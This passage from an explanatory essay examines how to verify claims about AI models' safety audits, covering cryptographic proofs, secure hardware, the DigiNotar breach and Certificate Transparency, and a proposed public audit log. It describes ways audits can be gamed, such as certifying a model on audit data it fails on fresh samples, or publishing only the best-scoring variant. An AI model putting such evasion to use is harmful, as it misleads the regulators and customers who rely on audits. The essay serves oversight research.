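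The mathematics gives a cheater almost no chance of passing by luck, but the software may contain mistakes. Solberg notes that FlashProve's protocol has a computer-checked proof of soundness, but its developers only tested the programs that implement it. Outsiders can at least inspect the code of both systems. They couldn't inspect the code of Attestable, a start-up that announced fast proofs in August. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review by the IT firm noze, found that Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat its measurements. A relying party would then have only the company's word that the proof works, although the proof was meant to remove the need for that trust.

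Sable's proofs also cover a whole-number version of the model rather than the original. On a standard text, the two versions had the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. If a developer tested the whole-number version and served the original, the proof would cover a model that its customers don't use.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses one for safety tests. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a secret key that nobody can extract, producing an attestation. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then send in the encrypted model and test. The environment runs the test, releases only the overall score, and signs a statement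 tying that score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. That statement goes into a public log. When a customer later asks a question, another environment loads the model, checks its fingerprint against the log and signs the answer.

This method keeps the auditor's requests secret from the developer, so the developer can't tune its safeguards to them. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer itself has to run the model on the requests and therefore sees them all.

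The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip. The overhead is much smaller on graphics chips with a secure mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer Blackwell chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* and measured a loss of about 1 to 3% with careful configuration and 30 to 40% with standard software. Both work at the company Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting low figures.

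This approach has low overhead, but it requires trusting the chip maker to design the seal well and protect its keys. Researchers defeated some hardware attestation in 2025. As noze points out, NVIDIA says the H100's secure mode is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. This matters more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because the company under review may own the machine. The auditor could insist on a machine in someone else's building. It could also repeat the test on chips from different makers, as Schnabl and colleagues discuss, but then a flaw in any one of the chips could leak the model.

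### What a proof adds to the 99% certificate

The earlier example of a chain assumed a 90% chance each that the requests were realistic, that the scoring was correct and that customers got the tested model. A pass then raised belief in the claim from 50% to 79%. A proof of the score would make correct scoring almost certain and raise that figure to 84%. Adding proofs or attestations for customers' own answers would establish which model they were using and raise it to 91%.

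No further proof of this kind would help, because the remaining 10% is the chance that the requests were unrealistic. A proof about 300 blunt requests is just as valid as one about 300 well-chosen ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on standard formats for AI documentation, likewise distinguishes a record's integrity, which cryptography can guarantee, from its truthfulness, which needs outside validation.

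The developer also has to decide what to put inside the proof. If its safeguards include a separate filter, it must commit to the filter as well as the model. The proof can include a scoring program but not a person's judgment of a partial answer. A proof does not cover earlier attempts, so a developer that privately tested 27 variants could publish a valid proof for the one that happened to score best. To prevent this, someone else could draw the test requests after the developer has publicly committed to a single model.

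### The argument that verifiability undermines accountability

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, accept that AI companies may be tempted to misrepresent their systems and that outsiders get too little access to check, but they object to the technical response. To build a proof, researchers have to turn a governance problem into a computational one. Paris and colleagues argue that the field does this on shared, unexamined assumptions and commits systematic fallacies as a result. Dishonest developers can exploit the loopholes this leaves, and the public ends up trusting a process that doesn't deserve it. Paris and colleagues want a more interdisciplinary field that develops non-technical checks alongside technical ones.

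Experiments support the point about loopholes. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a dishonest developer could certify a model at over 99% accuracy on the audit data when it scored under 30% on fresh samples, though they also propose a fix. Even when the developer is honest, people can trust a proof too much. In the example above, about one in eleven proven claims would still be false, and a hospital that treated a valid proof as conclusive would stop looking for the error.

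Developers of proofs of computation usually start from a narrower problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users can't check whether an answer came from the model they were promised. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have tampered with the text. These proofs suit that problem because which model produced an answer is a question about computation. They give much weaker support to a claim that "the safeguards work", which depends mostly on which requests were chosen for the test.

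Anthropic also suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. This is harder because a proof that a company carried out the training run it declared wouldn't establish that it had carried out no others.

Proofs can also make it easier to hold someone responsible. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's operator who, after an accident, has to show in court which model was driving and that it had passed an audit. The same proof would make it hard for the operator to lie about the model. But responsibility for the test itself could get lost. An evaluator that signs a certificate can be made to explain why it used blunt requests, but a fingerprint of a test set doesn't show who chose the requests or why. Developers should publish the test maker's name with every proof.

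Paris also co-wrote the paper on the lottery-based method described above, so she evidently doesn't think researchers should abandon such tools. In it, she and her coauthors warn that results on artificial data carry over to real users only if the two kinds of data are similar, which their method doesn't check.

### DigiNotar and the certificate logs

Web security has combined cryptography with trusted verifiers for decades. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it looks for a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that bank. The browser can quickly check the authority's signature, but it has to trust that the authority gave the certificate to the right party.

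In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, all with mathematically valid signatures. One was valid for Google's sites, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked some certificates, but didn't tell the public. The public learned of the Google certificate only in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from the Chrome browser, which carried its own list of acceptable keys for Google's sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

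Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which became a published specification in 2013. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and nobody can remove or alter an old entry without leaving evidence. Each log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then repeats the process with the results until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Proving that a certificate is among a billion entries takes about 30 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to come with evidence of logging.

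The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they help the site's owner find it. In September 2015 Google noticed a logged certificate for google.com that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without permission. Symantec at first reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google found more, Symantec's count rose above 2,500, and browser makers later stopped trusting its certificates.

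### A public log of AI audits

A similar log for AI could record each claim, the fingerprints of the model and the test, the evaluator, the dates and the result. A hospital could check whether an evaluator had withdrawn the 99% certificate, and compare the model's logged fingerprint with the one attached to the answers it receives. If an evaluator was found to have invented results, anyone could find its other certificates the same day. A regulator could pick audits at random to repeat. The log would also make it hard for the developer to backdate a report or show the regulator and customers different versions. If evaluators had to register their engagements before testing, the log would also reveal abandoned tests.

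The log would be much worse at exposing false passes. Google could recognise the false certificate because it knew which certificates it had requested, but nobody has equivalent knowledge about an AI audit. A false pass on the 99% claim would look the same in the log as a true one until someone repeated the test or an attacker succeeded.

Certificate authorities log their certificates because Chrome and other browsers reject those without evidence of logging. An AI audit log would also need large buyers, insurers or regulators to reject audits without such evidence. The technology matters less, because there may be only a few dozen such audits a year. An ordinary web page would provide most of the benefit if several organisations outside the industry kept copies and compared them.
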